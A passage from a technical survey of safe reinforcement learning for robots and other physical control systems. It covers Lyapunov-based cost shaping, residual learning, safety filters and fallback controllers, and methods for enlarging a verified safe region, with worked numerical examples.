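| Function W added to the cost | Factor by which the state multiplies per step, γ = 0 | Discount factors at which the best policy stabilises |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | above 0.33 |
| 0.5x² | 1.33 | above 0.20 |
| 2x² | 0.67 | all |
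| 4.24x² | 0.38 | all |

The last row uses the true optimal undiscounted cost as W, and the learner finds the best undiscounted policy without looking ahead (γ = 0). Although 2x² is too small to meet the condition on the running cost, it still produces a stable policy. Even 0.5x², which fails at γ = 0, lowers the discount factor that the learner needs. An imperfect W helps because learning corrects it. W + γṼ must decrease at each step, where Ṽ is the learner's own reshaped cost to come. A larger γ lets the learner correct more of the designer's mistakes but makes the learning problem harder.

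The theorem applies to a policy that is already close to optimal in every state. It gives no bound for the learner's earlier policies or for random exploratory actions, because W affects the learner only through costs it has already incurred. An untrained network may raise W in its first trial as easily as lower it.

### Why the added term changes the best policy

Adding rewards to guide a learner, known as *reward shaping*, is an old practice that can backfire. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle earned a reward for riding towards a goal and received no penalty for riding away. It learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning the reward during half of each lap.

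Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns each state a potential and adds to the reward the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one. In cost form, with W as the potential, the added term is γW(x′) − W(x). Over a long trial the intermediate values cancel and the added terms total −W(x₀) for every policy, so the best policy does not change. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward, apart from rescaling, may change the best policy unless one assumes more about the task.

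The term that Westenbroek and colleagues use lacks the γ in front of W(x′). The value W(x₁) enters the total with weight 1 at the first step and weight −γ at the second, which leaves 1 − γ. The same happens to every later value, so

Σ γᵏ[W(xₖ₊₁) − W(xₖ)] = −W(x₀) + (1 − γ) Σ γᵏW(xₖ₊₁).

The last sum depends on the policy unless γ = 1. Suppose γ = 0.5 and W starts at 8. One policy lowers W to 4 and then to 0, while another keeps it at 8 for one step and then lowers it to 0. Potential-based shaping gives both policies a total of −8. The Lyapunov term gives the first −6 and the second −4, so the learner prefers the first, which lowers W sooner. Since W is never negative, the term cannot reduce any policy's total cost by more than W(x₀), so a learner cannot keep gaining by riding in circles as the bicycle did.

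This difference is why the method helps with stability. Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy even when that policy is unstable. In the doubling system with γ = 0.2, no choice of potential can lower the growth factor of 1.38 found earlier. Adding the Lyapunov term with W = 2x² lowers it to 0.59, but the learner then no longer minimises exactly the designer's cost. At γ = 1 the two kinds of shaping coincide, and W acts only as an initial guess at the value function.

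*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) showed that, for Q-learning, Sarsa and similar algorithms, a learner that receives potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential added to its Q-values and receives no extra reward. If both choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state, as epsilon-greedy learners do, they behave identically after the same experience. The potential shifts the estimates of all actions in a state by the same amount, so it cannot affect the learner's first choice there. It influences behavior only after updates have spread the information, so it offers weak protection during the earliest trials.

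A poor potential can slow learning. Wiewiora notes that if the initial estimates are lower than the best achievable return, a learner on a task with a single goal may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to first reach the goal. Optimistic estimates avoid this in deterministic tasks, because every action the learner has tried looks worse than one it hasn't.

### Data needed on a quadruped and a cart-pole

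Westenbroek and colleagues tested their cost on two machines, using soft actor-critic, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, and γ = 0. The first was the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot that already walked under a model-based controller, but with large errors in forward speed because the controller's gains were badly tuned. A small network learned to correct the controller's commanded acceleration, with W designed from a simplified linear model of the body. After five minutes of data, collected in 30 ten-second trials, the robot followed the desired speed much more closely. In another experiment, the robot carried an unmodelled weight of about a third of its own mass, and one minute of data cut the tracking error to about one third.

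The second machine was a cart that had to swing up a 60-centimetre pole. Westenbroek and colleagues first trained a policy in simulation for about 15,000 simulated seconds with γ = 0.999, but the policy that succeeded in the simulator failed on the real cart. They then used the value function from simulation as W, kept the policy fixed, and trained a second network to add as much as 4 volts to a motor command limited to 10 volts. After one ten-second trial, the cart swung the pole up and balanced it, but the motion near the top was jerky and some starting positions still led to failure. After a second trial, the cart was reliable and recovered from several pushes. Each trial contained 5,000 control steps, which helps explain why so little time was enough.

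In simulation, Westenbroek and colleagues compare the Lyapunov term with a cost that penalises only distance from the desired motion. They tried a range of discount factors for both and report the best result for each.

| Simulated task | Steps with the Lyapunov term | Steps with the ordinary cost |
|---|---|---|
| Quadruped, following a speed | about 2,000 | about 24,000 |
| Quadruped, unknown load | about 22,000 | about 48,000 |
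| Five-link walker with all link masses doubled | 40,000 | not matched after 1.2 million |
| Pendulum, torque limit 20 | 2,500 | 46,000 |
| Pendulum, torque limit 4 | 99,000 | 194,500 |

For the walker, 40,000 steps correspond to 40 seconds of motion. The original controller fell within a few steps, as did the learner with the ordinary cost at that stage. The pendulum rows give the data needed to reach the first stabilising policy, and the benefit shrinks as W gets worse. The designer's W assumed unlimited torque and so favoured swinging straight up. This works with a strong motor, and the learner needed about 5 percent of the usual data. With a weak motor it fails, for the reason given earlier, and the learner needed about half the usual data.

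These figures measure how much data a learner used before it performed well. Needing fewer trials reduces exposure to risk, but Westenbroek and colleagues do not count falls or report the worst trial, so the comparison with Perkins and Barto's descent constraint remains incomplete. Both machines were also running an underlying policy that already did part of the job, so it is hard to credit the mild behaviour of the hardware trials to the cost term alone.

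### Lyapunov rewards for humanoid robots

Since 2025 several groups have used Lyapunov terms to train humanoid robots, mostly in simulation. *CLF-RL* (Li, Olkin and colleagues, 2025) computes a reference walking gait from a model and defines V as a quadratic function of the robot's deviation from it. One reward term favours a small V, and another penalises the learner when V fails to shrink at a chosen rate. On a Unitree G1 humanoid carrying a backpack with 3.55 kilograms of extra mass, the resulting policy walked much as it did without the load, while a policy trained with hand-tuned rewards drifted off course and hit a table.

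That comparison changes two things at once, because the hand-tuned rewards did not include a reference gait. A narrower test in simulation removed only the penalty on the rate of decrease. Both versions followed the commanded speed reasonably well, and the full version had a smaller steady error. Most of the advantage over the hand-tuned policy may therefore come from having a good gait to follow. *Chasing Stability* (2025) extends the approach to running. *MARCH* (2026), which trains humanoids to cross sparse footholds, says its V is unlikely to be a true control Lyapunov function but uses it because it steers training towards useful solutions.

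Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026), in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, asked what such rewards guarantee in theory. Their basic cost for each step is

βV(x) + ρ · max(0, V(x′) − V(x) + λV(x)),

where β and ρ are weights and λ is the desired fractional decrease per step. They assume that some control law can always achieve this decrease. That law would pay only the first part of the cost, which puts a ceiling on the best achievable total, and from the ceiling it follows that the optimal total shrinks by at least the fraction λ at every step. With λ = 0.1, it falls by at least 10 percent per step, whatever the discount factor.

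In practice the objective also penalises effort, and the result then holds only under a condition. Let r be the ratio of the stabilising law's effort penalty to the penalty on V. Close to the target, the condition of Olkin and colleagues reduces to r < λγ/(1 − γ). With λ = 0.1, γ must exceed 0.5 if the effort penalty is a tenth of the V penalty, and 0.91 if the two are equal. A learner that looks only a short way ahead may again incur a smaller penalty by letting the system drift.

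Olkin and colleagues also show that a learned policy within a fixed distance of the optimal one keeps the system near the target, in a region whose size depends on that distance. Policies trained on a mass pushed along a line stayed within the predicted bound from 2,000 sampled starting states. The proofs leave out the random actions the algorithm takes during training, the limits of the neural network and, for the humanoid, the impacts of its feet on the ground. For a machine that learns on its own hardware, omitting the random actions matters most.

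### Adding a learned correction to a working controller

The learned networks on the quadruped and the cart-pole also illustrate *residual learning*, in which the command is the sum of two parts:

u = (output of a fixed controller) + (output of a learned policy).

Two groups introduced it under this name in December 2018. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) had a robot arm slide a block between two standing blocks without tipping them over. A hand-designed controller could reach the gap but could not react to contact. When the standing blocks were aligned, it succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts both with and without a learned correction. When they were tilted by 20 degrees, it succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts without the correction and 15 of 20 with it. Training took under three hours on the real arm.

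In one of the six simulated manipulation tasks in *Residual Policy Learning* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2018), the controller pushed a block as if the table had normal friction, but the table was slippery and the block slid off the edge. After a million simulator steps, the controller with its learned correction brought the block to its target, while a learner starting from scratch had not yet learned to touch it. *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020) says the fixed controller helps by biasing exploration. The learner spends its time in the states that the controller visits, which are more useful to learn from.

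Silver and colleagues protect the first trials by setting the last layer of the network to zero, so the learned part initially outputs nothing and the robot behaves exactly as it would under the fixed controller alone. This protection can disappear quickly because the learner adjusts its policy according to an estimate of future cost, and an untrained estimate can make a good policy worse. They therefore train only the estimate until its error falls below a threshold. Exploration is a separate disturbance. The algorithm that Johannink and colleagues describe adds random noise to the command from the first trial on.

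The fixed controller's stability proof does not carry over to the sum of that controller and the learned correction. Johannink and colleagues claim stability only when the learned part is neglected. *Physical AI* warns that adding a correction does not guarantee stability without explicit bounds on the correction and assumptions about the dynamics. The correction θx in the earlier example, which destabilised a stable system once θ exceeded 0.5, is a very simple residual learner.

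### Bounds on the correction

Capping the size of the correction limits the deviation it can cause, even in the worst case. In the same example, the 2m limit on the deviation caused by random noise of size m also applies to any correction of that size, however the learner chooses it. The limit therefore holds throughout training, including during exploration.

Limiting the learner's correction to keep the system safe requires the fixed controller to be stronger than the correction wherever the system goes. The weak-motor pendulum, for example, needs its full torque of 0.225 to hold the rod 13 degrees from upright. If a learner may subtract up to 0.1 from the command, only 0.125 is certain to be available, which holds the rod at no more than about 7 degrees. This cuts the range of angles in which the rod is safe at rest nearly in half. A smaller cap would preserve more of that range but leave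 the learner less able to improve on the fixed controller.

*Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (2026) treats the size of the learned correction as something to regulate, and derives how close to its target a robot arm settles when that correction compensates for unmodelled forces. The arm settles within a radius that grows with the square root of the disturbance left uncancelled, so reducing that remainder to a quarter halves the radius. This bound is conservative because it allows for a correction that points in exactly the wrong direction, whereas training pushes the correction to cancel the disturbance. However, if the disturbance exceeds the budget that the designer reserved for it, the arm settles further from the target than planned.

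*Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (2026) freezes a stabilising policy and passes a bounded correction through a gate that regulates how much of it reaches the robot. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) limits the features, weights and gain of its correction separately, so the correction cannot exceed the product of these limits. The gain also decays when the robot is performing normally. The paper calls guarantees of global convergence intractable for walking robots with unknown faults and proves properties of the correction instead. Whether the robot stays upright depends on how large a push the frozen policy can absorb, so a limit on the command does not by itself show that the robot will stay upright.

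A designer can also check the learned correction against a Lyapunov function and override it when the function would rise. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) reports that in earlier work of this kind, on arms with many joints, the override was active about 70 percent of the time. At that rate, the learner has little influence on the motion.

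Other recent systems limit the correction for practical reasons and claim no stability guarantee. In *Hybrid Residual Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Book Insertion* (2026), a geometric controller moves a book forward only when it is well aligned with its slot, and a learned policy may adjust each movement within fixed bounds. *Res-HIL* (2026) describes Policy Decorator, a method that combines bounded corrections with gradually increasing exploration. Its own method relies on a person who steps in where the fixed policy fails. The person's corrections show the learner what to do there, which replaces some of the random exploration.

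### Warm starts

In a *warm start*, the learner begins from an existing policy or value estimate and may change all of it. The first trial is about as good as the starting policy, apart from exploration noise. Later trials have no fixed controller to fall back on.

A single gradient update can make a stable controller unstable. In the doubling system, the law u = −1.1x shrinks the state by 10 percent per step. The total cost from x = 1 is 11.6, and its slope with respect to the gain is about 99 because the law is close to the stability limit. A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01 moves the gain to −2.09, which brings the state almost to zero in one step. A rate of 0.02 moves it to −3.07, past the other stability limit, and the state then grows by 7 percent per step while flipping sign. Both updates go in the right direction, and the engineer cannot tell the safe rate from the dangerous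 one without knowing how the system responds.

Westenbroek and colleagues used a simulated cart-pole to compare warm-starting a policy with keeping it fixed and learning a correction. They tripled the cart's weight and friction and increased the pole's length, mass and inertia by 25 percent, after which the original policy failed from all ten test positions. One learner continued to train that policy with the original cost and γ = 0.999. The other kept it fixed and trained a correction with γ = 0, using the old value function as W. Over ten repetitions, the second learner reached a reliable swing-up sooner and scored better on the original cost. The correction method failed when they instead halved the pole's length and mass. They suspect the old value function was no longer a usable W for a pole that moved so differently.

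A poor starting policy does not always lower final performance. *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains a policy on demonstrations and lets the learner choose between that policy's actions and its own. With much worse demonstrations, the learner performed worse at first but reached a similar final level.

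## Fallback controllers and safety filters

A learner that starts from a working controller, or adds a correction to one, can still choose an action that ruins the trial. A safety filter checks each proposed action before it reaches the motors and replaces it when necessary. Perkins and Barto's wrapper around the robot arm's control laws did this by allowing a command only if the Lyapunov function would decrease fast enough. Most later filters are less strict and allow the system to move away from its target as long as a trusted fallback controller could still keep it safe afterwards.

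### Recoverability

Suppose a car is 10 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 6 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by 2 metres per second every second. Stopping from speed v takes v²/4 metres, so the car needs 9 metres and can still stop in time. The learner now proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second. If it does, the car covers 3.25 metres, which leaves 6.75, and reaches 7 metres per second, from which it needs 12.25 metres to stop. It has not yet hit anything or broken any rule, but even with the brakes fully on, it will hit the wall 1.2 seconds later at 4.7 metres per second.

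A state is *recoverable* if the fallback controller, starting there, would never violate a constraint. A filter based on recoverability accepts an action only if it leads to a recoverable state, and otherwise gives control to the fallback controller. If the system starts in a recoverable state, this rule keeps it safe indefinitely, because accepted actions and fallback actions both lead to recoverable states. This guarantee does not depend on the learner, so it holds throughout training, including the first trial.

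For the car, the rule excludes coasting as well as acceleration, because coasting for half a second would leave 7 metres and the car would still need 9 to stop. The gentlest braking it allows is about 1.3 m/s², which leaves 7.16 metres, just enough to stop. The rule also depends on knowing how hard the car can brake. On a wet road where the maximum is only 1.5 m/s², stopping from 6 metres per second takes 12 metres and the car has only 10, so the collision was certain before the learner proposed anything.

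Filters differ in how they test a proposed action and in what the designer must supply.

| Mechanism | Test for a proposed action | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability analysis | The next state lies in the largest possible safe set | A model, and a long computation beforehand |
| Barrier-function filter | The barrier function does not fall too fast | A valid barrier function and a model of one step |
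| Predictive safety filter | Some plan leads from the action to a small safe set | A model, the small safe set, and an optimisation at every step |
| Model predictive shielding | One fixed fallback controller, simulated from the next state, stays safe | A model and the fallback controller |
| Learned safety layer | A learned prediction one step ahead stays within a limit | Logged data and a margin |
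| Learned recovery policy | The estimated risk of a violation is below a threshold | Data that include violations |

### Filters that use a model

Reachability analysis works backwards from the forbidden states to find every state from which a violation is unavoidable. The remaining states form the largest possible safe set. For the car, this set contains every state in which the distance to the wall is at least v²/4. For most systems, a computer has to calculate the set on a grid of states, and Schoellig and colleagues note that the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the pendulum needs 10,000 points and the three-joint arm, which has six variables, needs a trillion. Once the set has been calculated, checking an action takes little computation.

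A barrier-function filter uses a smaller safe set that the designer can write down. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, used a step-by-step version of the barrier condition,

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) h(current state),

where η lies between 0 and 1. With η = 0.1, the system may use up at most a tenth of its remaining margin in one step. At every step the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the smallest correction to the learner's action that satisfies this condition and the motor's limits.

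The designer supplies an approximate model of the system. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that estimates a function and the uncertainty of that estimate, learns how the real system differs from the model. The filter assumes the worst case within the range of uncertainty, so it is restrictive at first and becomes less so as data accumulate.

Cheng and colleagues prove that if the optimisation problem has a solution that meets the barrier condition in every state of the safe set, the system stays in the set with a chosen probability, which depends on the width of the uncertainty range. Their example of a 95 percent range applies to one state at a time, so keeping the system in the set for a whole trial of many states with 95 percent probability would generally take a wider range. If the motor is too weak to meet the condition, the filter comes as close as it can. As long as the shortfall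 per step never exceeds ε, the system stays in a larger set where h is at least −ε/η. For example, a shortfall of 0.01 with η = 0.1 would let h drop to −0.1.

The guarantee depends on the choice of h. Distance to the wall alone is not a valid barrier function for the car. With η = 0.5, the filter would allow the half-second of acceleration and then require braking at only 1 m/s². Half a second later, the car would need to brake at 12.5 m/s², six times its maximum. Distance to the wall minus stopping distance would work, but it is a nonlinear function of speed, and Cheng and colleagues used only linear ones. They say that computing a valid safe set is non-trivial and computationally intensive, and they assume that the designer already has one.

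They tested the filter on a simulated pendulum whose motor was strong enough to hold the rod anywhere in the permitted range, within 57 degrees of upright. The filter's model overstated the rod's mass and length by 40 percent. Two standard learning algorithms never left the range during training with the filter, but left it by a wide margin without it. In a second simulation, the learner drove the fourth of five cars in a line and had to keep at least 2 metres from its neighbours. The filtered learners always kept this distance, while almost all trials without the filter had collisions, even late in training.

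At every step, a predictive safety filter searches for a plan that begins as close as possible to the learner's action, satisfies all constraints, and ends in a small set where a simple controller is known to be safe. This search removes the need to store a large safe set. If the filter finds a plan, it applies the first action and keeps the rest to follow if a later search fails. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) also accounts for model error by predicting a tube of states that widens with every step and tightening the constraints so that the whole tube satisfies them. The true state stays within the tube with a specified probability.

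The filter can approve more states when it plans further ahead. Suppose each plan covers only 2 seconds and must end with the car at a standstill. The car can lose at most 4 metres per second in that time, so at 6 metres per second the filter finds no plan, even if the wall is a kilometre away. Longer plans solve this but take more computation at every step. Model predictive shielding simulates one fixed fallback controller instead of searching for a plan, so it approves only states from which that controller is safe.

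Small deviations from the model can also leave the system in a state from which no plan satisfies the constraints. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) add a second optimisation problem that penalises constraint violations instead of forbidding them, so it always has a solution. They prove that following this solution brings the system back towards the states where the original filter works, and demonstrate the method on numerical examples.

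### Filters learned from data

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, replaced the model with a small neural network trained on logged data. The network learns how strongly an action a changes a measured quantity c, such as a temperature or a position, in one step:

c(next) ≈ c + g(s) · a,

where g(s) is the network's output in state s. A *safety layer* then makes the smallest change to the learner's action that keeps the prediction within its limit. As long as no more than one limit matters at a time, the answer is a short formula. For example, suppose a ball is at position 0.85, the limit is 0.9, and each unit of velocity moves the ball by 0.1 per step. A proposed velocity of 1 would take it to 0.95, so the layer reduces the velocity to 0.5.

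The safety layer predicts only one step ahead, so it does not test whether a state is recoverable. Dalal and colleagues intended it for systems in which changing the action over one or a few steps can prevent a violation, and they set each limit inside the true boundary to allow for inertia. The car would need a buffer as long as its stopping distance. With a buffer of one metre, even a perfect one-step prediction would let it accelerate for a full second, after which it would be 3 metres from the wall and moving at 8 metres per second. The formula also predicts no change when the action is zero, which suits a ball whose velocity the learner sets directly but not a car that keeps rolling.

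In four simulated tasks, two with a ball and two with a spaceship steered by thrust, learners with the safety layer never violated a constraint in ten runs per task. The spaceship has inertia, as the car does, but damping also slows it, and a buffer of 5 percent of the corridor's width was enough to prevent violations. Dalal and colleagues also tried penalising learners for approaching the walls, but all six penalty-zone widths they tested still led to many violations. The safety layer's network had first trained on 1,000 trials of random actions per task, each of which ended at the time limit or at the first violation. An engineer without existing logs would therefore still need a way to make such trials harmless, such as a conservative controller that takes over at the safety limit.

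The network's prediction accuracy was a poor guide to safety. Training it on trials that repeated one random action throughout made its predictions more accurate than training it on trials with a new random action at each step, but the resulting safety layer performed worse.

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) also learns the fallback controller. A *safety critic* estimates the discounted probability that an action will lead to a violation. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy trained only to reduce this risk takes over from the task policy. The critic and the recovery policy first train on recorded violations, which can be collected under human supervision, and continue to learn during the trials. Neither needs equations of motion, so the method also works from camera images.

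Discounting can make a safety filter miss a collision that is already certain. After its half-second of acceleration, the car hits the wall in 1.2 seconds. If it acts ten times a second, the collision is 12 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.8, the critic's correct estimate of the risk is then 0.8¹², or about 0.07, so a filter with a threshold of 0.1 would let the car continue. Without discounting, the correct estimate would be 1.

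Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five earlier methods. In six simulated tasks, it achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method. On a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, it achieved 3 times as many. The method reduces violations but does not rule them out, because the test and the recovery policy are both learned estimates.

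### CALF and the limit on the learner's lead

A controller that always reaches the goal can support a learner without a model or a safe set. CALF, the method that Osinenko and colleagues tested on a simulated mobile robot, combines such a controller with a learned *critic*, the learner's estimate Q of the cost still to come. CALF stores the last accepted value of this estimate, Q†. At each step it tries to refit the critic to recent costs under two conditions:

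Q ≤ Q† − ν,

C₁|s|² ≤ Q ≤ C₂|s|².

Here ν is a small positive number, |s| is the distance from the goal, and the designer sets the constants C₁ and C₂. If the fit succeeds, the system takes the learner's action and Q becomes the new Q†. If it fails, the critic keeps its old weights and the fallback controller acts until a fit succeeds again.

The critic therefore serves as a Lyapunov function, so nobody has to design one. Its lower bound, C₁|s|², ties it to the physical state. If the critic's estimate keeps falling while the robot stays where it is, the estimate reaches this bound and the next attempt to fit the critic fails.

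This rule limits how long the learner can control the system. Q† starts at Q₀, drops by at least ν with each successful fit, and stays positive, so at most Q₀/ν − 1 fits can succeed. After the last one, only the fallback controller acts, and it completes the task from whatever state the system is in. The proof that CALF reaches the goal depends on this limit.

The limit may be too high to matter in practice. In *A novel agent with formal goal-reaching guarantees*, Yaremenko, Dobriborsci and colleagues (2024) set ν to 10⁻⁶ and C₁ to 0.1 for a small wheeled robot that started 1.4 metres from its goal. The critic's starting value then had to be at least 0.2, so the learner's limit was at least 200,000 steps in a trial of only 500. They also list a maximum of 0.1 for ν. If that value applied at every step, the limit would be one step for a critic that started at 0.2 and about 20,000 steps for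 one that started at the upper bound of 2,000.

A small ν gives the learner more freedom but weakens the guarantee on arrival time. Without random disturbances, the bound is the maximum number of successful fits multiplied by the longest time the fallback controller needs. With 200,000 fits and 20 seconds, this is about 46 days. Because the number of successful fits is limited, the system eventually returns to the fallback controller's performance in tasks that never end, such as holding a position.

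CALF never forbids an action. Yaremenko and colleagues see this as an advantage over filters because the learner can explore every action in every state. However, CALF in effect assumes that every state is recoverable, because the fallback controller must reach the goal from every state, including any that the learner has steered into. No controller can do this for the car that has just accelerated towards the wall. CALF guarantees that the system reaches the goal, but not that it avoids collisions on the way. Under random disturbances, the probability of reaching the goal is at least as high as with the fallback controller alone. Reaching the goal here means coming arbitrarily close to it, and the theorem does not ensure that the system stays there.

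Yaremenko and colleagues tested CALF on a TurtleBot3 Burger, a two-wheeled robot. A circular patch 20 centimetres across, halfway along the straight line to the goal, limited the robot's speed to one centimetre per second, so driving straight through it would take 20 seconds. The fallback was a simple steering law. Two other learners, proximal policy optimisation and a modified Sarsa, first trained until they performed about as well as this law. Each learner then trained for at least 40 trials, with 20 repetitions.

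CALF reached the goal in every trial, the modified Sarsa in about half and proximal policy optimisation in at most 30 percent. CALF also had lower costs than the steering law alone and came close to a controller that planned ten steps ahead with a model. The comparison favours CALF in some respects. Forty trials are very few for proximal policy optimisation, and the published learning curves show the median of only the best quarter of trials. The real robot only reproduced the best trials of each method, so the experiment does not show how CALF behaves while it learns on hardware.

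### A cautious policy as the fallback

The fallback controller can itself be a learned policy, trained in a simulator or on old data to be safe rather than fast. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use such a policy in an algorithm called SOOPER, for tasks in which each trial has a budget d for harm. At step t, the learner's action a goes ahead if

cost so far + γᵗQ(s, a) < d,

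where Q is a pessimistic estimate of the cost to come if the cautious policy takes over after this action. Otherwise the cautious policy acts. For example, with a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 4, an action with an estimated future cost of 5 would go ahead, while one with a future cost of 7 would not. This is the recoverability test applied to a budget, because each accepted action leaves enough of it for the fallback.

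The estimate is pessimistic because it adds a penalty wherever the learned model of the system is uncertain. As data accumulate, the penalty shrinks and the learner gets more freedom.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every trial, including the learning trials. Expected cost is an average, so a single trial can still exceed the budget. If a crash costs 100 and the budget is 10, a policy that crashes in one trial in ten meets the constraint, ignoring discounting. The proof assumes that the model's uncertainty range always contains the true dynamics and that the cautious policy is at least as safe as the best policy in every state. Under these assumptions, the average shortfall per trial from the best policy approaches zero as the number of trials grows.

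Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, using cautious policies trained on slightly wrong dynamics. It stayed within the budget throughout training on all five and did as well as or better than every other method that did so. The reported costs are averages over 128 trials, so they do not show the worst single trial. In five repetitions on a remote-controlled race car that had to steer around three tyres, SOOPER earned on average about twice the reward of its cautious policy, and its average cost met the constraint throughout. These experiments used an ensemble of neural networks to estimate the model's uncertainty, and the proof applies only if such estimates are reliable. They leave to future work constraints that must hold in particular states and learning in one continuous trial without resets.

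### What the learner learns from an intervention

When a filter replaces an action, the learner can easily draw the wrong conclusion from the result. Suppose a learner driving a car proposes to accelerate near a wall and the filter brakes instead. If the learner records the result under braking, it gains no evidence about accelerating and may propose it again. Thananjeyan and colleagues avoid this by recording the result under the proposed action. The learner then trains as if accelerating near the wall made the car brake, and it can learn that proposing to accelerate there gains nothing.

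With this remedy, all rejected actions lead to the same braking, so near the wall the learner has no reason to prefer one of them over another. It may learn a policy that still proposes accelerating into the wall and is safe only while the filter is running.

Cheng and colleagues encountered another form of the problem. A standard learner improves its policy by making small changes to what the policy already does. If the policy steers into an obstacle and the filter steers around it, the learner keeps making small changes to steering that would cause a collision. They therefore add the filter's past corrections to the policy, so that each update starts from what the car actually did. Storing every earlier filter would be impractical, so they train a second neural network to learn the sum of the corrections.

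On the pendulum, the first policy was so poor that the rod stayed at the edge of the permitted range, and only the filter kept it from falling further. By the end of training, the learner kept the rod upright and the filter no longer intervened. The safety guarantee still holds with the second network because the filter checks the final command. A separate guarantee that limits how much each update can worsen performance may no longer hold.

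SOOPER trains the learner to avoid interventions by simulating trials in its learned model. A simulated trial ends when the cautious policy would take over, and the learner receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that this policy would go on to earn. If the learner can safely earn more by itself, training favors avoiding the takeover.

### Useful actions that a filter blocks

A filter can also reject actions that would have been safe. Suppose the wall has a gap and the learner can steer through it at 8 metres per second. Braking in a straight line from that speed takes 16 metres, so a filter with that fallback intervenes 16 metres from the wall, even though the learner's route avoids the wall. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a comparison of three such methods, describes this as a structural limitation, because the filters often judge safety by whether a fallback manoeuvre is feasible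 rather than by whether the learner's policy could safely continue.

A better fallback reduces the problem. A predictive filter that can plan steering as well as braking would find the route through the gap and let the learner continue. More data also helps, because both Cheng and colleagues' filter and SOOPER allow more actions as their models become less uncertain. Other methods use data to enlarge the safe set.

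A filter that intervenes too often also limits what the learner can find out. In the policy wrapper discussed earlier, the fallback supplied nearly all the actions at first, so those trials contained almost no evidence about the learner's own choices. Cheng and colleagues similarly argue that Perkins and Barto's method, which switches between designed controllers, overly constrains exploration. In the experiments described earlier, the resulting loss in final performance was modest.

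Filters can also speed up learning. In Dalal and colleagues' tasks, a trial ended as soon as the learner touched a wall, and in the spaceship tasks the learner earned a reward only when it reached the target. Only the learner with the safety layer succeeded at the spaceship tasks, because its trials lasted long enough for it to find the target. Cheng and colleagues' filtered learners also improved faster than the unfiltered ones on the pendulum. In both cases the filter kept the learner in the region where the good policies were. A filter slows learning when the best policy passes through states that the filter forbids.

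In that situation, the learner needs a reason to gather data near the edge of what the filter allows. Earlier methods often had a separate phase in which the learner ignored the task and explored only to enlarge the set of policies it could show to be safe. Wendl and colleagues point out that performance during such a phase can be arbitrarily poor. SOOPER instead adds a reward bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, so the learner extends its permitted range while working on the task.

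## Learning the Lyapunov function and enlarging the safe region

Most safety filters need a designer to supply a safe set or a fallback controller. Methods based on descent need a Lyapunov function, and no known method can find one for every nonlinear system. Optimisation software can search for one if the engineer knows the system's equations, but Zhang and Fan (2023) point out in *Learning to Stabilize High-dimensional Unknown Systems Using Lyapunov-guided Exploration* that the number of unknowns in such a search grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

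Researchers have therefore used data to do part of the designer's work. In some methods, the designer still proposes a Lyapunov function, and the learner determines the size of the region where it is valid. In others, a neural network learns the function itself.

The results support claims of three strengths. A *proof for a region* covers every state in it, as Perkins and Barto's theorems did for the control laws they designed. A claim *with a stated probability* allows for the chance that the data were misleading. An *observation in tests* covers only the trials run. If 300 trials from random starting states all succeed, an engineer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 100 such trials would fail, but trials from a small patch of starting states could still fail every time.

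### Growing a region of attraction from data

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) starts with a rough model of the system, a controller that stabilises it in a small region, and a candidate Lyapunov function L. The learner then tries to improve the controller and enlarge the region without leaving it.

A Gaussian process, as in Cheng and colleagues' filter, learns how the real system differs from the rough model. It predicts the next state for each state and action, with a margin of error, and the algorithm uses both to calculate the highest value L could have after the step.

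The region is a *level set*, the set of states where L is at most some number c, and the algorithm has to check that L falls throughout it. A computer cannot check infinitely many states, so it checks a grid of them and demands a little extra at each point:

highest possible L after the step < L now − Kτ.

Here τ is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point, and K limits how much the change in L can differ between two states one unit apart. The term Kτ accounts for the states between the grid points.

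In the earlier system xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + uₜ, without disturbances, the law u = −0.7x halves the state at every step. With L = x² on the interval from −1 to 1, K is 6.08. If τ = 0.01, L must fall by more than 0.061 at each grid point. At x = 0.5 it falls by 0.19, so the check succeeds if the model predicts the next state to within 0.06. At x = 0.25 it falls by only 0.047, so the check fails even with a perfect model. Some states near the target fail on any grid, because L is already close to zero and can fall only slightly. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that L falls near the target, since the starting controller already stabilises the system there.

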